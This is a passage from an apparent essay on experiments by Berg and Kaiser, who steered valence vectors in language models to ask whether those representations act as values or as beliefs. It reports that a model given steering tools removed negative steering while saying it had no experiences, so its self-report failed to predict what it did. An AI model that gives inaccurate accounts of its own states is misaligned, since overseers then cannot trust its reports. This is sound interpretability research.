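In five of the seven models Berg and Kaiser tested, $\Delta m$ rose with the strength of the steering and was negative when the valence was negative. The effect reversed, as it should, when they asked which zone the model would rather avoid. Most models could still repeat the zone descriptions accurately, so the steering hadn't simply impaired their recall. In the same five models, vectors for contrasts such as indoors versus outdoors had smaller effects. The other two models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, showed no robust effect with the original question.

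This is the closest thing so far to a successful test of Worley's bet. Anyone who says that these models choose what they dislike must also say that their representation of dread marks something as good and their representation of contentment marks it as bad. So fixing the sign now requires assuming that a pattern which human descriptions of good feelings evoke in a model also stands for something good in its decisions. This is weaker than the earlier assumption that the models choose well, but it is still an assumption about what counts as good, and nothing in the activations establishes it.

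The valence vector isn't always an input to choice, however. Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from successive stages of training. The vector was nearly the same in all of them, but in the earliest version it had almost no effect on which zone the model chose. Most of the effect appeared during direct preference optimisation, a stage in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it towards the better one. So a system can represent good and bad feelings without those representations determining what it does. Under the input definition, the vector in the earliest version doesn't count as the model's values.

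In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave the final version of this model tools for applying or removing the steering without explaining what the steering did. It removed strongly negative steering on about 35% of turns, random steering on about 7%, and positive steering on 4% to 5%. It did not seek out positive steering significantly more often than it used the tool when there had been no steering. In one conversation, it removed negative steering in the same turn in which it wrote that it had no personal experiences. Asking the model would therefore have been a poor way to predict what it did, although Berg and Kaiser stress that its behaviour doesn't show whether it feels anything.

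Berg and Kaiser's most awkward result for a valence theory of values came when they rewrote the descriptions so that a person called Maya visited the zones instead of the model. In the three models they tested, steering the text about Maya's visits changed the model's own choice as much as steering the text about its own visits had. The models also predicted that Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose the one with the better valence. The steering therefore seems to have left behind something like the information that a zone is good, which anyone could act on. That may be a value, but it would also be natural to call it a belief about the zone. Being able to read and alter every number in these models was not enough to determine which it was.
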